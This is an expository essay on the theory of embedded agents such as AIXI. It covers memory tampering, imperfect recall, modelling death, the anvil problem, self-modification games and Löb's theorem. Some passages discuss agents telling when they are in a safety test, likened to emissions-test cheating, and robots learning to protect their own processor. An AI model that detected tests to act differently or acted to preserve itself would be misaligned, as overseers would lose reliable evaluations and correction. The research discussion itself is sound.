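The agent would still take all the remaining actions, because they came before the altered observation. Its later actions also pass the test, because they respond to the altered record. With $N = 10$, after 1,000 steps the environment has tampered with the memory about 100 times, and the memory holds about 500 pairs.

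By erasing an agent's memories, the environment can also learn more about the agent than the agent can detect. An engineer could ask a robot a question, note the answer, erase the exchange and try a different wording, and the robot would remember only the last attempt. Some developers may want to be able to erase memories like this. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a safety test in a simulation is informative only if the agent can't tell that it is in one, so the agent must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. The paper compares an agent that can tell with the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised emissions tests.

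### What a trustworthy clock adds

An agent with a reliable clock would notice that a shortened memory has too few entries. The environment has to write a false past of the right length to deceive it, containing the actions the agent would have taken in that past. This is difficult because the environment is an ordinary program and the agent's planning is uncomputable, but it becomes possible if the agent settles into a routine that a program can predict.

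Orseau and Ring argue that the prediction-seeker does this. Suppose every observation is 0 in one environment and 1 in another. The agent soon predicts either one perfectly, and from then on its behaviour is computable. Its earlier choices may not be computable, but there are finitely many, so a program can store them as a list. Some program can therefore write out the complete history the agent would have had in either environment. This program shows the agent 0s until the routine begins, then switches the agent's memory at every step between the history of all 0s and the history of all 1s. Each history has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken.

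The same method works on the reward-seeker, which stops exploring in some environments. Making it explore more may not help, because to collect nearly all the available reward it must spend most of its time doing what it already knows to be best. An environment that can predict those periods can forge the agent's memory of them.

They argue that an environment can deceive the knowledge-seeking agent only finitely often. Forging the agent's history should require predicting its actions. If a program could always predict them, there could be two environments that respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to all others. The agent would never find out which one it was in, which contradicts an earlier proof that it eventually learns such differences. The environment must therefore eventually fail to forge the history.

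Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they haven't ruled out an environment that transforms the real history mechanically, without predicting anything. Swapping every 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because it would change the agent's first action, which is always the same, but some other transformation might. Their argument also seems to have a second gap. It shows that no program predicts *every* action, but an environment that changes only the most recent observation has to predict only the action that followed it, and could wait until that action is easy to predict. The finite limit is therefore better treated as a conjecture.

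An agent might try to protect its memory by encrypting it, but it can do this only if the environment lets it write to that memory. An environment that fills the memory with 0s whatever the agent does gives it no way to write there. Orseau also told Muehlhauser that obscuring a memory's contents could only delay an attacker.

### Why randomness can be necessary

A deterministic agent always takes the same action given the same memory. This makes the test of past actions possible, but it also lets the environment trap the agent. Orseau and Ring prove that in some environments every deterministic agent does worse than one that acts at random. In this proof, the memory can be any content on which the agent bases its choice and no longer has to look like a history.

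Suppose the agent has two buttons, left and right, and the environment follows these rules:

1. At steps 1 and 2 it pays nothing, whatever the agent presses, and sets the memory to $o_0$. It keeps its own record of the action at step 2, $a_2$.
2. At every later step it compares the agent's action with $a_2$. If they are the same, it pays nothing and sets the memory to $o_0$ again. If they differ, it pays 1 and sets the memory to $o_1$.

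At step 2 a deterministic agent finds $o_0$ in its memory and presses, say, left. At step 3 it finds $o_0$ again, so it presses left again. This matches $a_2$, so the agent gets no reward and its memory returns to $o_0$. The same thing happens at every later step, and the same is true of an agent that presses right. A deterministic agent therefore never finds $o_1$ in its memory, so what it would do in that case doesn't affect its average reward, which is 0.

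An agent that tosses a coin at every step differs from $a_2$ half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2. Orseau and Ring give the average for a set of actions $A$ as $1/|A|$, but this appears to be a slip. A random action matches $a_2$ with probability $1/|A|$ and earns a reward otherwise, so the average should be

$$1 - \frac{1}{|A|}$$

The two formulas agree for two buttons. With ten buttons, the rule gives 0.9 instead of 0.1.

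A little randomness can do even better than a fair coin. Take an agent that presses left with probability $p$ when its memory is $o_0$, and always presses right when its memory is $o_1$. If $a_2$ was left, the agent eventually presses right, reaches $o_1$ and earns 1 at every step from then on. If $a_2$ was right, it earns a reward on a fraction $p/(1+p)$ of the steps, because each reward takes it to $o_1$, where its next press earns nothing. Its expected long-run average is

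$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\,\frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is 0.67 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.995 for $p = 0.99$. But at $p = 1$ the agent is deterministic and earns nothing, so no policy of this kind has the highest long-run average. A higher $p$ also lengthens the wait for the first right press, which is about 100 steps for $p = 0.99$.

Hutter notes in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that in the ordinary loop some optimal policy is always deterministic, so AIXI never needs to randomise. After any history, each action has an expected value, and a random choice earns an average of these values, which can't exceed the highest of them. The agent can also choose differently after each history. If the environment above didn't change the agent's memory, a deterministic agent could press left at step 2 and right from step 3 onwards, earning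 1 every time. Resetting the memory makes steps 2 and 3 look the same to the agent, so it has to use the same rule for both.

Acting randomly can partly make up for a lack of memory. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes a world with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves it where it is. The action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other. An agent that always takes the same action loses $R$ at every step after at most one success, while one that picks between the two actions by coin toss averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn $R$ at every step after at most one failure. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that an optimal memoryless policy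 may need randomness only at observations that don't reveal the state of the world.

Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, say that a single player who forgets nothing never has a strict reason to randomise, but a player who forgets may have one. An example in the 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues works like a drive past three identical junctions. Leaving the road at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth 0. The driver can't remember how many junctions have gone by, so the probability $c$ of driving on is the same at each. The expected payoff is

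$$U(c) = 10c^2(1-c) + c^3$$

Always leaving earns 0 and always driving on earns 1. The best choice is $c = 20/27$, which earns about 1.83. A driver who could count would earn 10. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) find in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that there is no general upper limit on how much a player can gain from perfect recall.

Forgetting also makes the best policy harder to find. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the game, but with imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. When Tewolde and colleagues tried a leading commercial solver on such problems in 2026, it solved only tiny ones.

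### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring next consider an agent whose designers have told it that its memory may be false. It has only its present memory, $m$, to reason from, so it doesn't know what it did before or even how many steps have passed.

We can define the best policy for this agent as the one with the highest expected value at the start, averaged over all the environments in its prior. Someone can select this policy in advance without knowing how probable any particular memory is, but an agent that reasons from its present memory needs that probability to judge which environments were likely to have produced that memory.

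This reasoning leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it will have a new memory. It won't know then what its memory was before, so it will have to consider every earlier state that could have led there and what it would have done in each. Those choices depend in turn on what it expected to do later. AIXI avoids the regress because it knows its past and has to work out only its future.

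Orseau and Ring start with a simpler case, in which the agent takes no actions and each environment $q$ produces a fixed sequence of memories. They define the probability of finding $m$ in memory at some unknown step as

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the step weights. The inner sum covers every step at which $q$ produces $m$, so the agent doesn't need to know the time.

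Two of their examples show how this works. One environment produces the same memory $m$ at every step, and another goes through all possible memories without repeating any. Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the second environment produces $m$ at step 3. The first environment then contributes its full prior weight, and the second contributes only an eighth of its prior weight. If the two prior weights are equal, an agent that finds $m$ in its memory should consider the first environment eight times as probable as the second.

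The step weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many steps and the total has to be finite. The formula therefore gives early steps more weight, even though the agent has no evidence that it is at an early step. Orseau and Ring also consider counting only the first time an environment produces $m$, but they are not sure that this would give the right probability.

Philosophers disagree about a similar choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable is heads? If both wakings after tails count equally, the answer is 1/3, and if only the first counts, it is 1/2. With step weights that halve from one waking to the next, the formula gives 2/5. Tewolde and colleagues describe work showing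 that either 1/3 or 1/2 can lead to good decisions if Beauty combines it with a suitable decision theory, so we can't judge her choice of probability separately from how she uses it.

To include actions, Orseau and Ring consider every sequence of actions the agent could have taken and give equal weight to all sequences of the same length. If $n_{q,t}(m)$ is the number of sequences of $t$ actions after which $q$ produces $m$, their formula is

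$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\,\frac{n_{q,t}(m)}{|A|^t}$$

In one of their examples, the agent can output 0 or 1 and finds a string of $L$ ones in its memory. A "copycat" environment writes the agent's own actions into its memory, so only one of the $2^L$ possible action sequences leads to this string. Another environment writes a string of ones whatever the agent does, so all $2^L$ sequences lead to it. If the two environments' programs are equally long and $L$ is 20, the second environment contributes about a million times as much as the copycat.

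The formula stops the regress by ignoring what the agent knows about itself. An agent whose policy is to always output 1 would expect exactly this string from the copycat. The formula would still favour the other environment by a factor of a million, because it treats the agent's past actions as if they were coin tosses.

Orseau and Ring also mention a simpler estimate, in which a memory $m$ has a probability of about $2^{-K(m)}$. Leuenberger finds support for a similar estimate in a related problem, where a mind doesn't know its position in a sequence of mental states. If the universal prior also gives the probability of each position, the probability of being in a particular state is within a constant factor of that state's own universal prior. But his calculation has no separate actions, so it doesn't address the regress. Orseau and Ring conclude that there may be no perfect way to assign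 these probabilities.

### The environment as useful memory

An environment that stores information can also help an agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study agents that interact with their surroundings in the ordinary loop and can use traces there instead of remembering everything themselves. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded page, she knows that she has seen it unfolded.

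They prove that a history containing an artifact has at least one observation that the agent can drop without losing any information about what comes next. If $H$ is the full history, $H'$ is the shortened one, and $o'$ is the observation removed from it, then

$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H') + I(O_{t+1};o' \mid H')$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. The last term is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and already determines $o'$. The proof assumes that the artifact also determines *when* the agent observed $o'$, which their definition doesn't require. It also depends on the artifact being completely reliable. If someone else might have folded the page, the reader can't be certain what it tells her about her own past.

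The experiments use a maze of 13 by 13 cells. An agent learns to find a goal, receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches it, and then starts again. It sees a small black-and-white image of the cells around it, and the researchers vary what the image shows. The table gives how many times simple learning agents reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs. The number of weights per action measures how much an agent can store.

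| Visible in the maze | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path that leads away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

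An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights that saw no path. Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory when artifacts let it perform equally well with less capacity. However, the agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate memory. The path is also more like a signpost than a memory, since the researchers drew it and the agent may never have walked along it.

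The misleading path and the landmarks also helped many of the agents, which suggests that they used these marks to tell places apart and did not only follow them. Neural networks also tended to do better with the shortest path, although their gains were mostly smaller. For example, a three-layer network with 16 units per layer improved from 3,658 successes to 4,313.

The fading trail is the closest of these to real memory, because the agent produces it by moving and can read it when it returns. The agents received no reward for leaving or following a trail. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than agents with 400 weights and no trail. But without a trail, agents with 400 weights did worse than agents with 256, which makes the trail look more helpful in this comparison. Among agents with 256 weights, the trail raised the average number of successes from 6,842 to 7,599,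 or about 11%.

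## How much of this can the interaction loop already represent?

An agent in Hutter's loop can predict some kinds of harm to itself. Orseau made this point to Muehlhauser with the example of a falling anvil. If we count the agent's sensors and limbs as part of the environment and leave only its brain outside, the agent can predict that the anvil would crush them. The agent would then get no more information or reward and could no longer affect anything, so it has a reason to step aside.

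In the loop's terms, the agent's hypothesis is that after a certain action, every later percept will be blank and have a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. A short program can produce such percepts, so AIXI gives this hypothesis some weight from the start.

AIXI still has to learn which actions lead to this result. It might learn by seeing an anvil crush another robot, or by losing one of its two cameras to a smaller object. Designers could also make the reward fall when something strains the robot's body, which would work much as pain does in people. If the first anvil destroys the whole body, AIXI learns too late. But this can happen to any agent that starts without knowledge of its environment, wherever its program runs.

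Orseau thought we can quite safely use the traditional loop as long as we assume that the robot's skull and brain don't break or age, and that drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields don't affect them. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it expects to.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics already has a way to represent the end of the interaction. Its beliefs form a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at that step:

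$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

For example, if an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other percept a probability of 0.3, there is a 0.2 chance that no percept arrives and the agent dies. A policy chooses its next action only after it receives a percept, so without one the interaction stops.

We could also model death as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided the reward in the death state is 0. They convert the first model into the second by adding a "death percept" and assigning the missing probability to it. This leaves the expected total unchanged because rewards of 0 add nothing to it. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although death doesn't appear in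 its formula.

This makes AIXI unusually sensitive to the reward scale its designers choose. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten steps left. It can take a safe route and earn 0.6 at every step. It can take a shortcut, which has an even chance of killing it before it earns anything and otherwise lets it earn 0.9 at every step. Or it can jump off a cliff, which kills it immediately. The table gives the expected total for each option after we add the same constant to every reward.

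| Added to every reward | Safe route | Shortcut | Cliff | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | Safe route |
| −0.4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | Shortcut |
| −1 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | Cliff |

Normally, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect an agent's choices, because it changes the value of every option by the same amount. Here the constant changes the reward only while the agent is alive. If death were an explicit state whose reward changed with the others, the totals in the last row would be −4, −5.5 and −10, and the agent would still take the safe route. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice in either model, since 0 stays 0.

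Martin and colleagues prove how AIμ, the version of AIXI that knows the true environment, behaves in the two extreme cases. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

One suggestion is that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. Once an agent became capable of destroying itself, it would have a reason to do that instead of improving itself further. But a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

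### Why survival makes AIXI overconfident

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it can only learn from the steps it survives. For example, one environment might kill the agent with probability 1/10 at every step, while another produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Each time the agent survives a step, the safe environment gains weight relative to the dangerous one. The only evidence against the safe environment would be the agent's death, which the agent can't learn from.

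If these are the only two candidates and they start with equal weight, the agent initially estimates its risk at the next step as 5%. After surviving 10 steps it estimates 2.6%, and after 50 steps about 0.05%, although the true risk is still 10%. A preference for simple environments may only delay this decline. If the safe twin needs a program ten bits longer, the dangerous environment starts with 1,024 times its weight, but the safe twin overtakes it after 66 steps.

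Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of its risk of death tends to zero, whatever the true risk. But if the true risk is 10% at every step, the chance of surviving 50 steps is about 0.5%, so hardly any agents would live long enough to become that confident.

AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. Suppose that walking is perfectly safe and jumping off a cliff is certainly fatal. If AIXI always walks, its survival is no evidence about jumping, so it can keep believing that a jump would kill it.

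This account of death covers a crushed processor as well as crushed sensors, because the interaction ends either way. It doesn't cover a blow that leaves the robot running a different program, because the percepts then continue. AIXI's initial estimate of its risk of death also has little to do with physical danger. The missing probability in its prior comes from programs that stop producing output, and the weights of those programs are set before AIXI has any evidence about robots or anvils.

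### What AIXI learns when something overrides its actions

The loop can reproduce some cases in which the environment replaces the agent's program. In the earlier example with three buttons, each press of the left button gave the environment an even chance of installing a program that always pressed the third. An ordinary environment can have the same effect without changing the program if, after each press of the left button, it has an even chance of treating all later presses as presses of the third. Every plan then has the same value as before, so the best plan is still to press right and then left. AIXI's hypotheses include such an environment as long as the replacement program is computable.

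To give this hypothesis enough weight, AIXI has to learn from milder interference. What it learns depends on whether its history records the action it chose or the action its body carried out. AIXI's formula doesn't settle this, because it assumes the two are always the same. The formula specifies what AIXI does after histories it could have produced itself, but not after "off-policy" histories, which contain actions it would not have chosen. Fox's *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that a careful definition of AIXI's off-policy behaviour may solve the anvil problem in practice.

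The argument compares two definitions. We can apply both to a robot that gets a reward of 1 when its arm moves right and 0 when it moves left. Near a certain magnet, its processor malfunctions and the arm moves at random. The robot's program chooses right, but its camera shows the arm moving left.

- **Recording the movement.** The robot's history says that it moved left and got nothing, which is what it would expect from moving left. It treats the movement as its own choice, like someone who takes over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. It learns nothing about the magnet, and expects to earn 1 at the next step by choosing right.
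- **Recalculating the choice.** The robot ignores the recorded actions. For each past step, it works out what it would have chosen given its percepts up to then, and treats that as its action. Its history now says that it chose right, saw its arm move left and got nothing. After a few such steps, it expects a reward of only 1/2 near the magnet and has a reason to stay away.

The robot that recalculates can also adapt. If the magnet reliably reversed every movement, the robot would learn to move right by choosing left.

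To state this mathematically, let $f(a' \mid a)$ be the probability that the body carries out $a'$ when the program chooses $a$. For a single step, we can combine this interference with the environment $\mu$ to form a new environment:

$$\mu_f(e\mid a)=\sum_{a'} f(a'\mid a)\,\mu(e\mid a')$$

If an agent recalculates its choices and its actions are subject to $f$, then in $\mu$ it receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI does in $\mu_f$. This holds because the recalculated choices depend only on the percepts, so summing over the actions the body actually took gives the probabilities of $\mu_f$. The interference is then part of the environment, and AIXI can learn about it like any other part, provided $f$ is computable.

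The proposed solution to the anvil problem relies on this result. Before engineers give the robot powerful limbs, they interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways while it watches. The simplest explanation of what it sees is that physical changes to a particular box alter the effect of its choices. The robot should infer that crushing the box would permanently stop its choices from having any effect. It would therefore protect the box, even though it has no hypothesis in which the box *makes* those choices.

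The equality of probabilities is a theorem, but the step from a magnet to an anvil is an informal argument about which hypotheses are simple. That argument also requires the engineers to find ways of tampering that leave the robot able to learn afterwards. The robot must remember its percepts accurately and be able to repeat its earlier planning correctly. If the tampering changes its memory or permanently changes its planner, the recalculated choices may differ from the original ones.

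Improvements to an agent's processor are harder to represent than damage to it. An agent can easily simulate a damaged version of itself that always presses the same button, but it generally can't simulate a successor much more intelligent than itself. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, so none of them can contain an exact copy of AIXI. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, and might treat its own earlier mistakes as interference that a faster processor would reduce. It's unclear whether this would lead it to seek more computing power.

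Other proposals change what AIXI predicts, as in a variant analysed by Wyeth and Hutter that draws actions and percepts from one universal distribution.

### A game in which the other player reads the code

Many people assume that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof of this, so Wyeth and Hutter investigated it. But there are specific games that an embedded AIXI can't win.

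In one such game, a player and a trader are robots in a world with two cells. The player starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and the trader starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player's score is the value of all the cargo that robots in the left cell are carrying. The trader will exchange its cargo for the player's only if it can verify beforehand that the player will keep to the deal.

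The trader can't simulate the player's whole program, so it looks only at the first eight registers of the player's memory. It wants to find a short program there that will drop the player's cargo at the next step and then wait. A player can therefore win as follows:

1. It moves to the right cell.
2. It writes the required program into its first eight registers.
3. It drops the $1 cargo while the trader drops the $100 cargo.
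4. It picks up the $100 cargo.
5. It returns to the left cell.

A short program with these instructions built in scores $100 every time. Suppose instead the player's machine runs AIXI*tl*, the time-bounded version of AIXI, and the robot carries out whatever command AIXI*tl* puts in the output register. AIXI*tl* can move, lift and drop, but it has no command that rewrites the first eight registers, so it never scores $100, however large it is and however many times it plays.

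This game is fairer than an environment that stores a copy of one agent's code and punishes that agent, because the trader would accept any player that committed itself in the required form. The result is consistent with Hutter's proof that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as every agent within certain limits on time and length. That proof assumes that an agent can affect the environment only through its actions, but the winning program also affects the trader through the contents of its memory.

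AIXI*tl* doesn't necessarily make any wrong predictions here. It could learn exactly how the trader behaves and conclude that none of its available actions is worth more than keeping the $1, which is the best possible choice within the interaction loop.

AIXI*tl*'s formula assumes that the agent will still be AIXI*tl* at the next step. If it could write to its own registers, it would therefore have no reason to be careful with its code, and would probably destroy itself by experimenting before it learned anything useful.

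A safer version runs AIXI*tl* inside a wrapper program. In each cycle, the wrapper gives AIXI*tl* a description of the robot's memory as its percept, and AIXI*tl* outputs a complete new program as its action. The wrapper backs up AIXI*tl*, installs and runs the new program, then restores AIXI*tl* when that program finishes. Every program in the chosen language eventually stops and none can reach the backup, so a bad choice can't damage AIXI*tl*.

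With the wrapper, rewriting the registers is an ordinary action, and AIXI*tl* could learn to choose a program that wins the game. The trader allows the waiting program to hand over to any other part of the memory, so there is room for the backup. The failure therefore depends on how AIXI*tl* is connected to the robot.

But AIXI*tl* doesn't control the wrapper or the backup, and can't represent either as part of itself. A stricter trader could require the rest of the memory to be empty, or something could corrupt the backup while the new program was running. The designers would have to foresee the problem and build another wrapper.

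### A game in which thinking gives off heat

In another game, the second player doesn't need to read any code. It has a thermometer and refuses to cooperate whenever the first player's machine heats up. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If the second player refuses, each gets 1. The first player can instead exploit the second, getting 3 and leaving it with 0, but finding out how takes a long calculation.

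The best approach is to cooperate without doing the calculation, which earns 2. AIXI*tl* runs an enormous number of programs before every action, so its machine always heats up and it earns 1. It can't choose to compute less, because the amount of computation is part of its definition, not one of its actions.

The wrapper might help here too. If AIXI*tl* knew the game was about to start, it could install a simple program that always cooperates, and the machine would stay cool until the backup returned. But it would have to finish computing before the other player started measuring the machine's temperature.

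People couldn't win these games by will alone either. We can't rewrite our brains to prove that we will keep a promise, and we can't stop them from producing heat. This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a model of very capable agents, but a weaker defence of it as an ideal, because other programs on the same machine do better.

### An agent simulated by its environment

The wrapper starts with an agent outside the environment and adds actions that reach further into it. Lewandowski and colleagues instead start with an agent that the environment simulates, and ask when it is equivalent to an agent in the interaction loop.

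Their environment consists of cells that each hold one of a finite number of symbols, as in the Game of Life. It must be able to simulate any algorithm, and every cell must follow the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite set of these cells. Some hold its input $x$, some its output $y$, and the rest its internal state $\theta$. Two functions describe what it does:

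$$y = \pi(x;\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x;\theta)$$

The function $\pi$ gives the output, and $u$ gives the next internal state $\theta'$. In machine learning terms, $\pi$ is the policy and $u$ is the learning rule.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier, that such an agent is equivalent to a policy with an internal memory if its input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that can affect its internal state during one of its own steps. (One such step may take several steps of the environment.)

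When this condition holds, the policy acts in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard reinforcement learning model in which the environment's state changes according to fixed rules and the agent sees only part of it. Here the state is the configuration of all the cells, the agent observes its input cells, and its actions are the contents of its output cells.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the condition. If the surrounding cells and the internal cells together determine the next internal state, and the surrounding cells are the inputs, then $u$ already contains everything that happens to the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues do not show that agents of practical interest meet the condition.

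They also point out that being simulated limits the agent in two ways. The agent can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small parts of the environment. And if the environment takes several steps for each of the agent's, the agent can't follow everything that happens around it. AIXI has neither limit, because its computation takes up no space and finishes before the next percept arrives.

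### Testing an agent that has to keep learning

To study continual learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent the goal of "interactivity" described earlier, under which its behaviour should be complex but predictable from its past. No program can calculate interactivity in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent contains a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the total squared error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the total if it keeps learning. If the errors add up to 40 without further learning and 10 with it, the score is 30. A predictor that has stopped learning scores 0 because the two totals are the same. The result that an agent must keep learning therefore follows almost directly from the definition of the score.

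In the experiments, the agent's only input is its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. There is no outside world to observe. A neural network chooses the next action, and a linear model predicts future ones. At every step, the agent simulates ten actions ahead and adjusts the network to increase its score.

The researchers compared two kinds of network with up to four layers. Linear networks, which only add and multiply by weights, maintained their scores. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. ReLU networks, which also set negative values to zero between layers and are much more common in practice, lost their ability to score well, and their actions had no predictable pattern. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot.

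Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method may partly explain the difference. Planning ten steps ahead with a four-layer network is like training a network with 40 layers, which can be unstable. The predictor was also linear in every case, which may have favoured linear networks.

These experiments test the goal of continual learning, not what happens to an agent whose environment computes it. The networks ran on an ordinary computer, and nothing in the experiment could damage them or change their code.

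### What the equivalence leaves out

When the condition holds, describing the simulated agent as a policy in a partially observable process doesn't change the predicted sequence of configurations, and the agent's finite memory still limits it. But the terms for the parts of the loop no longer have their usual meanings.

An observation, for example, is now anything that reaches the agent's internal cells. If a glider hits the agent and erases its memory, the glider counts as an observation and the empty memory counts as the result of learning.

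What a programmer would call the agent's program is part of $\theta$, so the environment can overwrite it at any step, even though the functions $\pi$ and $u$ never change. They are fixed only because they describe how the environment's own rules act on those cells.

The condition also restricts only what reaches the agent, not what leaves it. In the Game of Life, the cells just outside a square respond to the cells just inside it, whether or not the inside cells are output cells. Since the state of the process includes the agent's own cells, a trader in this environment could still read the player's registers, which Hutter's loop doesn't allow.

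Every simulated agent that meets the condition corresponds to a policy, but many policies don't correspond to any agent that would fit in the available cells. Solving the partially observable problem in the usual way may therefore produce a policy that the agent can't carry out. This happens in the earlier environment that resets the agent's memory, where the best policy requires the agent to distinguish between steps that look the same to it.

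## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about a world that contains it?

An embedded agent that tries to predict the consequences of its actions must also predict its own calculation. Orseau and Ring claim that their definition "circumvents this issue entirely" because it ranks initial programs by their results. The best program may reason about itself a lot, a little or not at all, depending on what works best in its environment.

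This definition settles which program is best once someone has specified the environment's probabilities and the utility function. It gave the heart and shield a definite value even though neither bit could reason. But it doesn't tell us how the best program would think or how a designer could find it, just as defining the best chess move as the one that leads to the best result doesn't tell us how to play chess.

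*Embedded Agency* objects that Orseau and Ring rely on a kind of super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent can't see reality from outside, but it too must choose which agent to put into the world whenever it considers rewriting itself. Unlike AIXI, it can't assume that its future versions will behave well, so it has to check. Fallenstein and Soares examined how it might do this with formal proofs.

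### An agent that needs a proof

Their agent has a simple default plan, such as doing nothing, and a clever but possibly unreliable program called the suggester. After an observation $o$, the suggester can propose an action $a$, along with a proof that $a$ is at least as good as the default action $d$:

$$EU(o,a) \;\ge\; EU(o,d)$$

Here $EU(o,a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes $a$ if the proof is valid and $d$ otherwise. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, a bad suggester can't make the agent do worse than its default plan.

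Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They chose it because they expect self-improving systems to use some form of it when those systems need to be very confident about source code.

An action can also install new code. Suppose the suggester proposes a successor with the same design that runs faster. The agent could try to justify the change like this:

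1. At its next decision, the successor will either take its own default action or act on a proof that its verifier has accepted.
2. The successor's default plan is at least as good as the agent's present one.
3. If the successor acts on a proof, it has proved that its action is at least as good as its default.
4. Whatever the successor proves is true.
5. The successor will therefore do at least as well as the agent's present default plan.

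(The model also includes a probability that something will prevent the successor from making a normal decision at all, and the agent counts the utility of that case separately.)

A person could use the same reasoning to justify building the original agent. But the agent has to prove every step within its own proof system, and it can't prove step 4 if the successor uses the same system.

### Löb's theorem

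If $\Box X$ stands for "$X$ is provable", step 4 becomes $\Box X \to X$ for every statement $X$ that the successor might prove. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a proof system can establish this only for statements it can already prove. In symbols,

$$\Box(\Box X \to X) \to \Box X$$

The theorem applies to any system that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. To see why it holds, suppose that such a system has proved $\Box X \to X$. We can construct a sentence $S$ that means "if $S$ is provable, then $X$ is true". The system can then reason as follows:

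1. Suppose $S$ is provable. Then "if $S$ is provable, then $X$" is provable, because that is what $S$ means. The system can also prove that $S$ is provable, by checking the proof. Putting these together gives a proof of $X$.
2. By assumption, if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true. So if $S$ is provable, $X$ is true.
3. This conclusion is $S$ itself, so the system has now proved $S$.
4. Since $S$ is provable, $X$ follows from step 2.

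If $X$ is the false statement $0=1$, then $\Box X \to X$ means that the system never proves $0=1$, or in other words that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this about itself would also prove $0=1$. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the result as a limit on self-trust, because a proof system can't trust itself about a statement unless it already knows the answer.

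### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent and its successor both use ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, which most mathematicians believe to be consistent. The agent can't prove that all of ZFC's theorems are true, so it can't use the argument above to approve the successor, even if the only change is obviously harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

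The agent can still approve a successor whose decisions it can check individually. If it can prove that a new program will press a certain button, it doesn't need to trust the program's reasoning. But an agent often wants a successor because the successor can work out things the agent can't. *Embedded Agency* compares this to planning a drive in an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses a route in advance and trusts her later self to handle the details.

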